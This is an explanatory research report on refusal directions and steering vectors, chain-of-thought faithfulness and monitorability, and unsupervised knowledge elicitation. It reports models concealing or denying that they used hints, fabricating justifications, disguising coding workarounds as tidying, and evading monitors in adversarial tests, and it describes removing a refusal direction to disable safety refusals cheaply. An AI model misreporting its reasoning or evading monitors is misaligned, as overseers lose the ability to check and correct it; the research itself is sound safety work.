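The claim that refusal has only one direction has held up less well. Wollschläger and colleagues replaced averaging with a search for any vector that made the model refuse harmless requests when added and, when removed, made it answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones. They found cones of such vectors, where a cone is the set of all combinations of a few basic directions with non-negative weights. Every model they tested had cones of up to five dimensions, although the vectors sampled from them worked less well as the number of dimensions grew.

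Directions at right angles can still interact, because later layers mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore set the stricter condition that removing one direction must not change how strongly the activations express the other at any layer. Several directions met it, though each new one tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more together suppressed refusal better than removing the original difference-in-means vector.

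A search like this may find directions that the model never ordinarily uses. To check, the researchers looked for text that would suppress one of the new directions when appended to a prompt. The text they found got harmful answers 36% of the time, so inputs can at least affect that direction. They also concede that the search aimed for the same target answers every time, which may have kept it from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

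In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared the directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Typical values were between 0.4 and 0.6, so the directions clearly differed. Yet adding any of them had almost the same effect on how often the model refused. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse, for example by citing a policy or by asking for missing information.

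Removing the safety direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests, but the models still declined roughly 30–50% of incomplete or unsupported requests. A single direction therefore seems enough to control whether a model refuses on safety grounds, even though it doesn't capture everything the model represents about refusing.

Recognising harm also appears to be separate from refusing. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, describes experiments in which Zhao and colleagues found a separate direction for each. So a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it.

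### Steering that reverses

Refusal may be an unusually easy behaviour to steer. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested contrastive activation addition on one Llama and one Qwen model, using 40 datasets, most of them about an attitude or personality trait. Every question had two answers, one of which showed the behaviour. They measured how much the model favoured that answer at seven steering strengths and fitted a straight line to the results. A positive slope means steering worked as intended, and a negative slope means it did the opposite.

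Earlier studies had mostly reported averages, which can hide reversals. If a vector has a slope of 2 on half the questions and −1 on the other half, the average of 0.5 looks like a modest success. In several of the datasets, Tan and colleagues found negative slopes for almost half the questions.

The multiple-choice format was part of the cause. Steering worked better on some datasets when the wanted answer was option A, and on others when it was option B, even though the researchers had balanced the two options in the data they used to compute the vectors. The two models tended to be steerable on the same datasets. Vectors that had worked before usually still worked when the researchers added instructions to the prompt, but less well on average.

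*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that a vector is more likely to work when the activation differences within each pair of examples point in similar directions and the two groups of activations lie well apart. Refusal fits this pattern, at least across languages. Ivanova found that harmful and harmless prompts were most clearly separated in English, where the refusal direction works well, and least clearly in Bashkir. A developer could check both signs before relying on a vector, though even a good vector may work less well than a plain prompt, as happened in AxBench.

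By this report's standard, the claim that one direction can control safety refusals is confirmed for open chat models that don't reason before answering. Separate groups have replicated it, and it has held across different model families and languages. The wider bet about high-level behaviours is narrowed. Steering changes some of them predictably but fails or has the opposite effect on others, and for most behaviours nobody knows in advance which will happen.

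### Open weights and closed models

Researchers could check the refusal result quickly because the test only requires reading and changing activations, which anyone can do with a model they can download. The vector is a difference of averages, so computing it takes no training. Arditi and colleagues published their code in June 2024, and by February 2025 Wollschläger and colleagues had repeated and challenged the result.

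Commercial services usually return only text, so outsiders can't run the same test on Claude, Gemini or the models behind ChatGPT. Arditi and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for such models. Yang and colleagues, whose experiment requires the unaltered chain of thought, point out that these services don't show it, so outsiders can't run that experiment either.

Developers of closed models can examine the models' internals. Anthropic has steered a Claude model that recognised tests, and both Anthropic and Google use probes. This work suggests that simple directions carry useful information in closed models too. It doesn't show that a single direction controls refusal in those models, and all the refusal experiments described here used open models.

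### A success that exposes a weakness

Arditi and colleagues present their result both as proof that studying a model's internals is useful and as a warning. Safety training had taught the models to refuse, but they could lose that behaviour and keep their other abilities. Yamaguchi and colleagues cite related evidence that such training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer.

The discovery probably does only modest practical harm. Although disabling refusal in a 70-billion-parameter model cost less than $5 in computing, Arditi and colleagues argue that the method hardly changes the risk of publishing weights, because people could already undo safety training by fine-tuning.

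This seems like a success for alignment research, even though it made no model safer. The experiments showed that a model can refuse nearly every harmful request even if its training didn't change it deeply. They also give developers a way to test improved training methods, by checking whether refusal becomes harder to separate from the rest of the model.

Reasoning models provide some early evidence on this. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason about safety rules in its chain of thought, and its decision whether to refuse borderline requests formed gradually. In one of the models trained on DeepSeek's outputs, the first sentence often determined the decision. Yamaguchi and colleagues caution that the two models also differ in size, so the training may not be the cause.

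The direction itself has been less useful to defenders. Joad and colleagues found that steering a model more strongly along it made the model refuse more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones.

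## Whether a model's written reasoning shows what it relied on

Reading a reasoning model's chain of thought doesn't require access to the model's activations. The text can also affect what the model does, as in Yang and colleagues' steering experiments, where it helped keep the model refusing. People often confuse two different bets that rely on this text.

The strong bet is that the chain of thought is faithful, meaning that it shows what influenced the answer. A doctor could then read a model's reasoning about a diagnosis and know why the model reached it. The weaker bet is that the chain of thought is monitorable, meaning that an observer, usually another model, can catch misbehaviour by reading it, even if it leaves out some influences.

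Many researchers have relied on the strong bet. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) looked at 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought in a model or dataset, and estimated that 244 also treated the text as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of the 42 medical papers. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued for the weaker bet. They expected monitoring to miss some misbehaviour and wanted developers to use it alongside other safeguards. They also warned that the opportunity to monitor models this way might be fragile.

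### Biased prompts and damaged reasoning

If the right answer to every worked example in a prompt is option A, a model may lean towards A on the next question. Turpin and colleagues tested biases of this kind in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They compared similar prompts that differed in a biasing feature, and found that the feature changed the models' answers but that the models never mentioned it in their reasoning. According to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024), a bias towards wrong answers could lower accuracy significantly, and the models often wrote reasoning that rationalised the wrong answer.

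The blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* criticizes how people use such results, but accepts that this one rules out the naive view that the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer.

Turpin and colleagues had used prompts designed to mislead their models. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) used ordinary multiple-choice questions and altered the reasoning instead. They collected a 175-billion-parameter assistant's reasoning on eight sets of questions, then cut each chain of thought short after every sentence to see what the model would answer at that point. If the answer is already fixed before the reasoning starts, the reasoning can't have produced it.

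They also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning. In one question, 30% of a fictional people own a TV and 24% of those own at least four. The model had correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model continued from the error, got 6% and chose a wrong option, so on that question, at least, it was using what it had written.

The table gives results for five of the eight sets. The lowest possible score, 0, means that tampering with the model's reasoning never changed the answer, and a higher score means that the model depended more on it.

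| Questions | Reasoning cut short | Mistake inserted | Accuracy gained from reasoning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 |
| Logic problems (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.8 |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

On the algebra problems, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On the three easiest sets, it did so less than 10% of the time, so the model had in effect settled on an answer before writing most of the text. The logic problems show that a model can depend on its reasoning even when the reasoning adds almost nothing to its accuracy. *RFEval* (2026), a later benchmark that inserts misleading reasoning, also found that a model's accuracy does not indicate whether its reasoning is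 faithful.

Two further tests were more favorable to the view that the written reasoning shows what the model relied on. When rows of dots replaced the reasoning, the model did no better than with no reasoning, so the benefit didn't come just from extra computing time. Rewording the reasoning hardly affected accuracy, so the model probably wasn't hiding useful information in its choice of words.

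Larger models generally did worse on these tests of faithfulness. On seven of the eight question sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues suspected that the more capable model could often answer without the reasoning. An experiment with sums supported this explanation: models relied on their reasoning less when the sums were easier. The researchers had no independent record of how the model reached its answers, so each test could rule out one kind of unfaithfulness, but none could prove that the reasoning was faithful.

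### Planting a hint

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length. The researchers asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint that pointed to one of the options. The hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A, or a snippet of code that appears to be the program for marking the answer. If the model switched to the hinted option, the hint presumably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

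Models don't always give the same answer twice. For *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same 198 difficult science questions twice, without any hints. Of the 52 it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. A model that switches to the right answer by luck hasn't relied on a hint, so it would be unfair to call its reasoning unfaithful for not mentioning one.

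A correction has to estimate how many of the hinted answers are really due to the hint. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a simple one. Write a₁ for the share of questions on which the model gives the hinted answer when the hint is present, a₀ for the share on which it gives that answer anyway, and *m* for the share of hinted answers whose reasoning reveals the hint. Then

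R = (a₁ − a₀) / a₁
score = min(1, m / R),

where *R* estimates the share of hinted answers that the hint caused.

Suppose researchers ask 1,000 questions, and the model picks the option the hint points to 150 times without hints and 600 times with them. Then a₀ is 0.15, a₁ is 0.60 and *R* is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75, so the hint accounts for about 450 of the 600 answers. If the reasoning reveals the hint in 180 of those 600 answers, the uncorrected rate is 30%. The corrected score is 0.30 / 0.75, or 40%, which is the same as 180 out of 450.

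Anthropic's correction assumed that a guessing model is equally likely to pick any option. METR objects that a model can often rule out one or two options first, so the correction underestimates the chance of a lucky switch.

Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian press account, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in only 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek's R1 in only 39%. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often made up false justifications for these answers instead of saying they had used the hints.

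These rates were better than those of older models. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models acknowledged such cues significantly more often than models without reasoning training, but cautioned that this doesn't make them highly faithful. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases that go beyond omission, in which models denied seeing any hint while using it to answer.

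The rates behind these averages also vary widely. In Anthropic's earlier tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the professor's opinion 60% of the time and the marking code 0% of the time. METR found that such rates depended on small details of how the prompt presented the hint, so the gap does not establish that the model is more candid about flattery than about cheating.

Researchers also dispute how much it proves when a model doesn't mention a hint. Exame reports that Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, in a paper presented in July 2026, showed that a hint can shape the written steps without the model mentioning it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures.

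Even so, these experiments refute the strong bet as a general claim, so readers can't assume that whatever decided the answer appears in the chain of thought. METR repeated Anthropic's original test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and got the same results within the margin of error. The two groups were not wholly separate, since one of METR's contributors, Tamera Lanham, had led the 2023 study at Anthropic.

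### Hints that need no reasoning

METR doubted that this result had much bearing on the weaker bet. A model can take in a remark that the answer is A while it reads the prompt, without writing anything down, so there is little reason to expect the remark to appear in its reasoning. But planning subtle sabotage takes many steps, and a model that can't do them all internally has to write some of them in its chain of thought, where an observer can read them.

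To test this, METR wrote 131 hints of varying difficulty. In one, a note in a code repository gave the expected answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR then asked each model to decode the hints without reasoning. It classified a hint as trivial if the model put at least 99% probability on the right answer, and as requiring a chain of thought if the model put 1% or less on it. The three hints that METR copied from Anthropic's setup were trivial for every model it tested.

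METR also replaced the multiple-choice questions with hard mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers, which made lucky guesses very unlikely. It used only problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the hint.

The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 235B. METR used a more relaxed standard than Anthropic's, accepting reasoning that either acknowledged the hint or showed every major step in decoding it. A model that claims to have multiplied 8 by 2 because of a dream fails Anthropic's standard, but passes METR's if it shows the rest of the calculation. Among 21,272 runs with hints that required a chain of thought, METR found only three in which the reasoning plausibly failed its standard, and it wasn't sure about those.

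It then built a detector from another model, OpenAI's o3, which saw the problem, the reasoning and the answer but not the hint. The detector caught 99.3% of the runs that used a hint and correctly identified 96.2% of the runs that didn't. It still caught about 99% when the hints were trivial, even though the models often failed to acknowledge those hints. Unfaithful reasoning can still reveal that a model used a hint, for instance because it doesn't look like an honest attempt at the problem.

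Such a detector would be less useful the rarer misbehaviour is. If 100 of 100,000 runs involved misbehaviour, it would catch about 99 of them but also flag about 3,800 runs without any, so only about one in 39 flagged runs would involve misbehaviour. METR says the detector's error rates may not be low enough for every application.

The experiment was also rather artificial. Models tended to ignore the hints, so METR had to tell them forcefully to use the hints. The runs with hints used different prompts and problems from the runs without, which may have made the two easier to tell apart. Expert prompters spent 119 hours trying to make the models hide their reasoning and failed on the hard hints, but METR did not try training a model to hide its reasoning.

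Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind did similar work at the same time. According to *Claude, GPT, and Gemini All Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), they found that the chain of thought is more faithful when a model needs it to complete the task.

### Scoring the monitor

When the aim is to catch misbehaviour, it makes sense to measure how often the monitor is right. OpenAI built a set of tests for this in *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, December 2025). One model does a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. OpenAI still uses the tests and describes them in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), its report on testing its new flagship model.

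In some of the tests, OpenAI plants a hint or makes some other change, and the monitor has to tell whether it influenced the answer. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that requires a particular theorem, and the monitor has to identify which steps the model took. In the rest, the monitor has to tell whether the model's output has some property that OpenAI can check separately, such as cheating on a coding task. OpenAI repeats the tests with monitors that see only the chain of thought, only the actions and final output, or everything.

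*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains that the score, called g-mean², is the share of positive cases that the monitor flags (the true positive rate) multiplied by the share of negative cases that it clears (the true negative rate). A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no negative cases. One that decides by coin toss scores 0.25.

Planted hints again need a correction for chance. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) gives the full formula,

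g-mean² = TPR × √(TNR₀ × TNR₁),

where TPR is the true positive rate after dividing by *R*, TNR₀ is the true negative rate without the hint, and TNR₁ is the rate when the hint is present but the model gives some other answer. In the invented example with 1,000 questions, suppose the monitor flags 360 of the 600 hinted answers, twice as many as mention the hint outright. TPR is then 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80. If the two true negative rates are 0.98 and 0.92, the score is 0.80 × 0.95, or 0.76.

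Guan and colleagues found that monitors generally did better when the model reasoned for longer, and did substantially better when they could read the reasoning than when they saw only the model's actions. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rate whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored highly on difficult benchmarks. The test measures how models reason by default, and Emmons and colleagues say it can't replace tests on models trying to evade a monitor.

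By the end of 2025, three organisations had evidence that gave reasonable confirmation of the weaker bet for the models of the time, at least on tasks those models couldn't do without writing out their reasoning.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is also better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it.

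On average, monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra at most reasoning lengths, though the gap narrowed when the reasoning was long. Monitors that saw everything usually did worse too. The main reason is that Astra writes less, and more often writes little or nothing, so the monitor has less evidence. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of the same length, much of the difference disappeared in several tests.

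It persisted in some tests. In a test with health questions, a patient's opinion in the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave a rationale that looked independent of it. This is close to what Turpin and colleagues saw in 2023. In a test with coding tasks that can't be done honestly, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol more openly called it a way around the rules. OpenAI does not take the wording as proof of deliberate concealment.

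Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on its predecessor. This was partly a real improvement, because Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. But in one test Astra scored better only because it was worse at hiding a violation.

Astra could sometimes evade monitoring in adversarial tests where OpenAI told it to. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide necessary reasoning inside innocent text, and its other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can behave better than the last one and still be harder to check, in which case people have to rely more on tests of its behaviour.

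Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a December report from the UK AI Security Institute, that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to a Chinese press account, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing out its reasoning, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier models. The institute also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

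One result from the institute suggests that giving a monitor more text to read can make it worse at catching violations. Exame reports that a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, checked records of a simulation in which GPT-6 Astra had committed violations. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. Plausible explanations in the reasoning may have led the monitor to dismiss violations, but nobody has established the cause, and OpenAI did not say how many records the comparison used. The institute suspects that models from the same family share blind spots. It couldn't easily test this because OpenAI had temporarily asked it to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning.

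The weaker bet therefore holds only in a narrower form. Reading the chain of thought still helps catch misbehaviour when the model reasons at length, but it is less reliable on the newest models than the 2025 results suggested, and in at least one setting it made the monitor perform worse.

### Why the verdict can expire

METR's argument applies only to tasks a model cannot do without written reasoning, and the set of such tasks changes over time. A task that required written reasoning in 2025 may not require it in 2026, even if nobody has tried to make models more secretive. METR itself expected that models might eventually do such tasks without a chain of thought. Lanham and colleagues' comparison of large and small models had shown the same tendency three years before Astra.

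OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) reports that models that predict text better after their initial training can do more without written reasoning, as can models with certain changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give a model more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. In some of the study's tests, however, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors, according to the Russian business magazine Инк.

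Models' control over their reasoning changed especially fast. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. In Astra, this control increased during reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had not seen in previous models and could not yet explain. OpenAI was fairly confident that it had not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought, for example by rewarding particular reasoning steps.

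Architecture is the most contested cause. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* explains that a recent change lets OpenAI's models compute for longer before they produce each token of the chain of thought, so more of the work may not appear in the written reasoning. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. OpenAI is quite confident that the change did not cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, but how much the change contributed to Astra's ability to work without a chain of thought remains open.

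*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* argues that training a model to reason more efficiently does not always make it harder to monitor. Инк reports that a smaller model with a long chain of thought sometimes matches a larger one with a short chain and is easier to monitor, but needs more computing, which is expensive for a company that handles millions of requests.

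The answer can change with each model, so someone has to keep measuring it. OpenAI has released data and code from its tests so that other developers can report comparable figures, and it has added results for its older models to those models' system cards. In Astra's system card, OpenAI promises not to accept further loss of monitorability beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to unfamiliar situations.

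## Finding what a model believes without labels

A model's activations may hold information that its chain of thought leaves out, including information that contradicts its answer. A linear probe might detect whether the model represents a statement as true, but people can't label training examples for questions that only the model can answer.

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) bet that a probe trained without labels could find what a model takes to be true. The probe would be trained only to be consistent, so that if it classed a statement as true, it classed the negation as false. They expected few other features in the model to follow this pattern.

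This mattered for supervising models with more knowledge than people have. A model that imitates human text can repeat human misconceptions, and RLHF can reward false answers when raters don't notice the error. Burns and colleagues imagine a model trained to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players gain by lying. The model might learn to lie undetectably while still representing that it is lying somewhere in its activations. A method that didn't rely on the model's outputs or a person's judgement could still work.

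The wider problem is getting a model to reveal what it knows when people can't check the answer. It is called eliciting latent knowledge, after a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. They studied the worst case in theory, whereas Burns and colleagues wanted to make progress on existing models. "Knowledge" here means information in the model that makes its predictions reliably good, which need not resemble human belief.

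### One statement and its negation

The method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts with yes-or-no questions without labeled answers. For "Are cats mammals?", it gives the model the question followed by "Yes", then the question followed by "No", and records the activations each time. The most obvious difference between the two versions is the last word. CCS removes this difference by subtracting the average "Yes" activations from those of each "Yes" version, and the average "No" activations from those of each "No" version.

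A linear probe then turns each version into a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training adjusts the probe to reduce the average over all questions of

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The consistency term, on the left, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 for every input, so the confidence term, on the right, penalises the probe unless at least one of the probabilities is close to zero.

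Suppose the probe gives p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2 for the question about cats. The consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, for a loss of 0.05. If p⁺ and p⁻ were both 0.5, the loss would be 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The final answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, here 0.85, so the probe classifies "cats are mammals" as true.

If the probe had given 0.2 for "Yes" and 0.9 for "No", the loss would also have been 0.05. Minimizing the loss can therefore separate true answers from false ones, but it doesn't identify which are true. Burns and colleagues scored each test set twice, reading high outputs as "true" and then as "false", and reported the higher accuracy. They also sketched a way to choose between the two readings without labels.

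### The first results

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested six language models on ten datasets, including film and product reviews, news topics, story endings and common sense. The averages exclude one model that had already trained on nine of the datasets. Across the other five models, the paper's label-free method, CCS, was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly got 67.2%, after a correction for any general preference for one answer. Logistic regression with the true labels got 83.7%, so CCS closed only about a quarter of the gap between asking directly and using labels.

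CCS also stayed accurate when a model's answers got worse. Putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA, the only model this affected much, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model stayed above 82%. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so the prefix may have confused it rather than misled it. That makes the result weaker evidence that a probe can find what a model knows despite its output.

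Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which data vary most. When the researchers applied it to the differences between the "Yes" and "No" activations, it scored 70.1%, almost as much as CCS, without using the consistency of truth. They took this as a sign that truth is a prominent feature and easy to find, but it turned out to be a warning about CCS. Scott Emmons argued in May 2023 that CCS's accuracy came mostly from the pairs of prompts and very little from the consistency loss.

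### Banana, shed and Alice

A year after the original paper, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google, December 2023) proved that the loss doesn't single out truth. A probe can get a perfect score by tracking any property that divides questions into two groups. For example, it could answer p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every question with an even number of letters, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for every other question. The probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always zero, so both terms of the loss are zero.

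A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. For any probe, we can pick any set of questions and replace both probabilities on each with one minus their value. This changes the answers to those questions but not the loss, provided that the confidence term treats 0 and 1 alike. (The original term didn't quite, and Farquhar and colleagues corrected it.) So for any probe that finds the truth, and any other set of answers, there is a probe that gives those answers with the same loss.

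The proofs show that such probes exist, but as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, they don't show that a linear probe on real activations can express them or that training would find them. In practice, training might still find a probe that tracks truth, because truth is more prominent than a feature like the number of letters.

The experiments mainly used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. In one, the researchers took prompts containing positive or negative film reviews and added "Banana" to the end of half of them, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. PCA and a standard clustering method then sorted the prompts by the added word, and so did CCS in many of its 50 runs, which differed only in their random starting values. Accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, no better than guessing.

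Ending examples in "Banana" is artificial, so the next experiment used a more natural prompt. It described Alice as an expert on film reviews and gave her opinion of each review, which the researchers had assigned at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive. Farquhar and colleagues note that a probe could do this without representing Alice, by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice.

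That explanation doesn't work for a subtler version, in which Alice never gave an opinion on the question at hand. Earlier examples in the prompt showed her naming the topic of each text correctly unless it was about a company, which she mislabeled because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS runs gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while doing well on everything else. PCA and clustering mostly gave the right answer.

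The proof showed that the CCS loss gives no reason to expect a probe to find the truth, and the experiments showed that the probe does in fact learn other things. If there had been only experiments, a supporter of CCS could have called them artificial or hoped that a better optimiser would fix the problem. The proof alone would have left open the possibility that the letter-counting probe was mathematically possible but might never be learned in practice. The experiments were also easy to check, because the researchers knew the correct answers and the feature they had planted.

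Collin Burns, who helped develop CCS, has since co-written a paper that accepts this point. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) cites the critique and agrees that CCS often fails to find knowledge because other prominent features are consistent too. By this report's standard, the claim that consistency under negation picks out truth is refuted.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to fix the problem by keeping the loss and changing how the data is prepared. The method groups similar activations and normalises each group separately, to remove distractions such as the added words. Later researchers tried it in a few tests and didn't find that it changed the overall conclusion.

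### Probes with labels

Logistic regression trained on true labels still worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. The activations therefore contained the information needed to predict those labels, but CCS had no way to pick it out.

For questions people can't answer, labels help only if a probe trained on easy questions also works on hard ones, and there is some evidence that it can. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a probe only on simple labelled size comparisons, then used it to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. It reached an AUC of 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B. No other method they tried got above 0.75 when at least 99% of the commands available for training were safe, as they usually would be in practice.

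On the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, though, the same probe scored only 0.67. The probe was also tested on political claims labeled separately for accuracy and political leaning. Its answers matched the leaning better than the facts, even though the prompt asked whether each claim was factually correct. Labels on an easy task don't guarantee that the probe has learned truth rather than something correlated with it.

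### Consistency returns

Wen and colleagues brought consistency back in a different form. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), doesn't train a probe. It searches for a complete set of labels that make sense together, then fine-tunes the model on them. The score for a set of labels *D* is

U(D) = α × Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D),

where yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ, *P* is the probability that the model gives to that label, I(D) counts logical contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The new ingredient is the sum, called mutual predictability. It is high when the model could guess each label from the others.

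Suppose a model labels four claims true or false: lying is more harmless than honesty, the reverse, cheating on a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. The two claims in each pair must have opposite labels, which leaves four possible sets of labels. If the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 when the labels favor honesty and correct code, the log probabilities sum to 4 × log 0.9, about −0.42. If it gives each label a probability of only 0.6 when they favor honesty and cheating, the sum is about −2.04. With α = 50, ICM scores the two sets −21 and −102, so it selects the first. CCS would score both sets equally well.

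Checking every possible set of labels is impossible for thousands of examples, so ICM starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. It repairs contradictions as it goes, keeps changes that raise the score, and occasionally accepts one that doesn't.

The table gives the accuracy of Llama models on three tasks, with CCS probes for comparison.

| Task | Fine-tuned on supplied labels | ICM | CCS |
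|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

Each Alpaca label was a single person's judgement, and ICM did better than training on those labels. Wen and colleagues also tried a task at which models beat people, picking which of two blog posts a man had written. People were right 60% of the time and ICM about 80%, the same as training on the true answers.

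They then used ICM to train a reward model, and used that reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. An existing Anthropic reward model scored this assistant about as high on average as an assistant trained with commercial-quality human labels. The ICM assistant was better at chat and safety but worse at mathematics and code. With 5,000 examples, however, the ICM reward model was less accurate on average than the one trained on human labels.

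ICM can only bring out concepts that are already prominent in the model. When a good poem was defined as one that mentions the sun, ICM did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun was not part of the model's own idea of a good poem.

### Tests in 2026

Wen and colleagues thought their results seemed too good to be true, so they ran extra checks and had one co-author repeat the work with separate code. Attempts to reproduce the results outside that team have gone badly. In *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues ran the published code with settings that the original team confirmed. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the method had labelled 256 examples, and someone without true labels wouldn't know when to stop.

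Much simpler methods did nearly as well as ICM. Showing the model a few examples with random labels recovered 53–93% of the performance gap between giving it no examples and giving it many correct ones. Feeding the model's own predictions back to it as examples, with contradictions removed, recovered 83–100%. ICM's scores are therefore weaker evidence for mutual predictability than they seemed, because these tasks are not very demanding.

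The TruthfulQA result is also flawed because the consistency rule used the true labels to group the answers to each question. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that isn't a seat of national government. The method in effect learned that London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg were either all right or all wrong, so recognising one wrong answer was enough to identify the others.

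On GSM8K and Alpaca, increasing the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000 raised the accuracy of models trained on true labels by around ten percentage points. The simple unsupervised methods gained much less or collapsed. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM at that size, partly because ICM was so slow.

*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) reports more favourable results. ICM's labels worked better than equally accurate but less coherent ones on all four datasets tested, by about eight points on two opinion surveys. Coherence evidently helps a model work out which point of view to adopt. But opinion surveys have no true answers, only the ones people gave, and a coherent point of view can be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues made much the same objection to CCS earlier.

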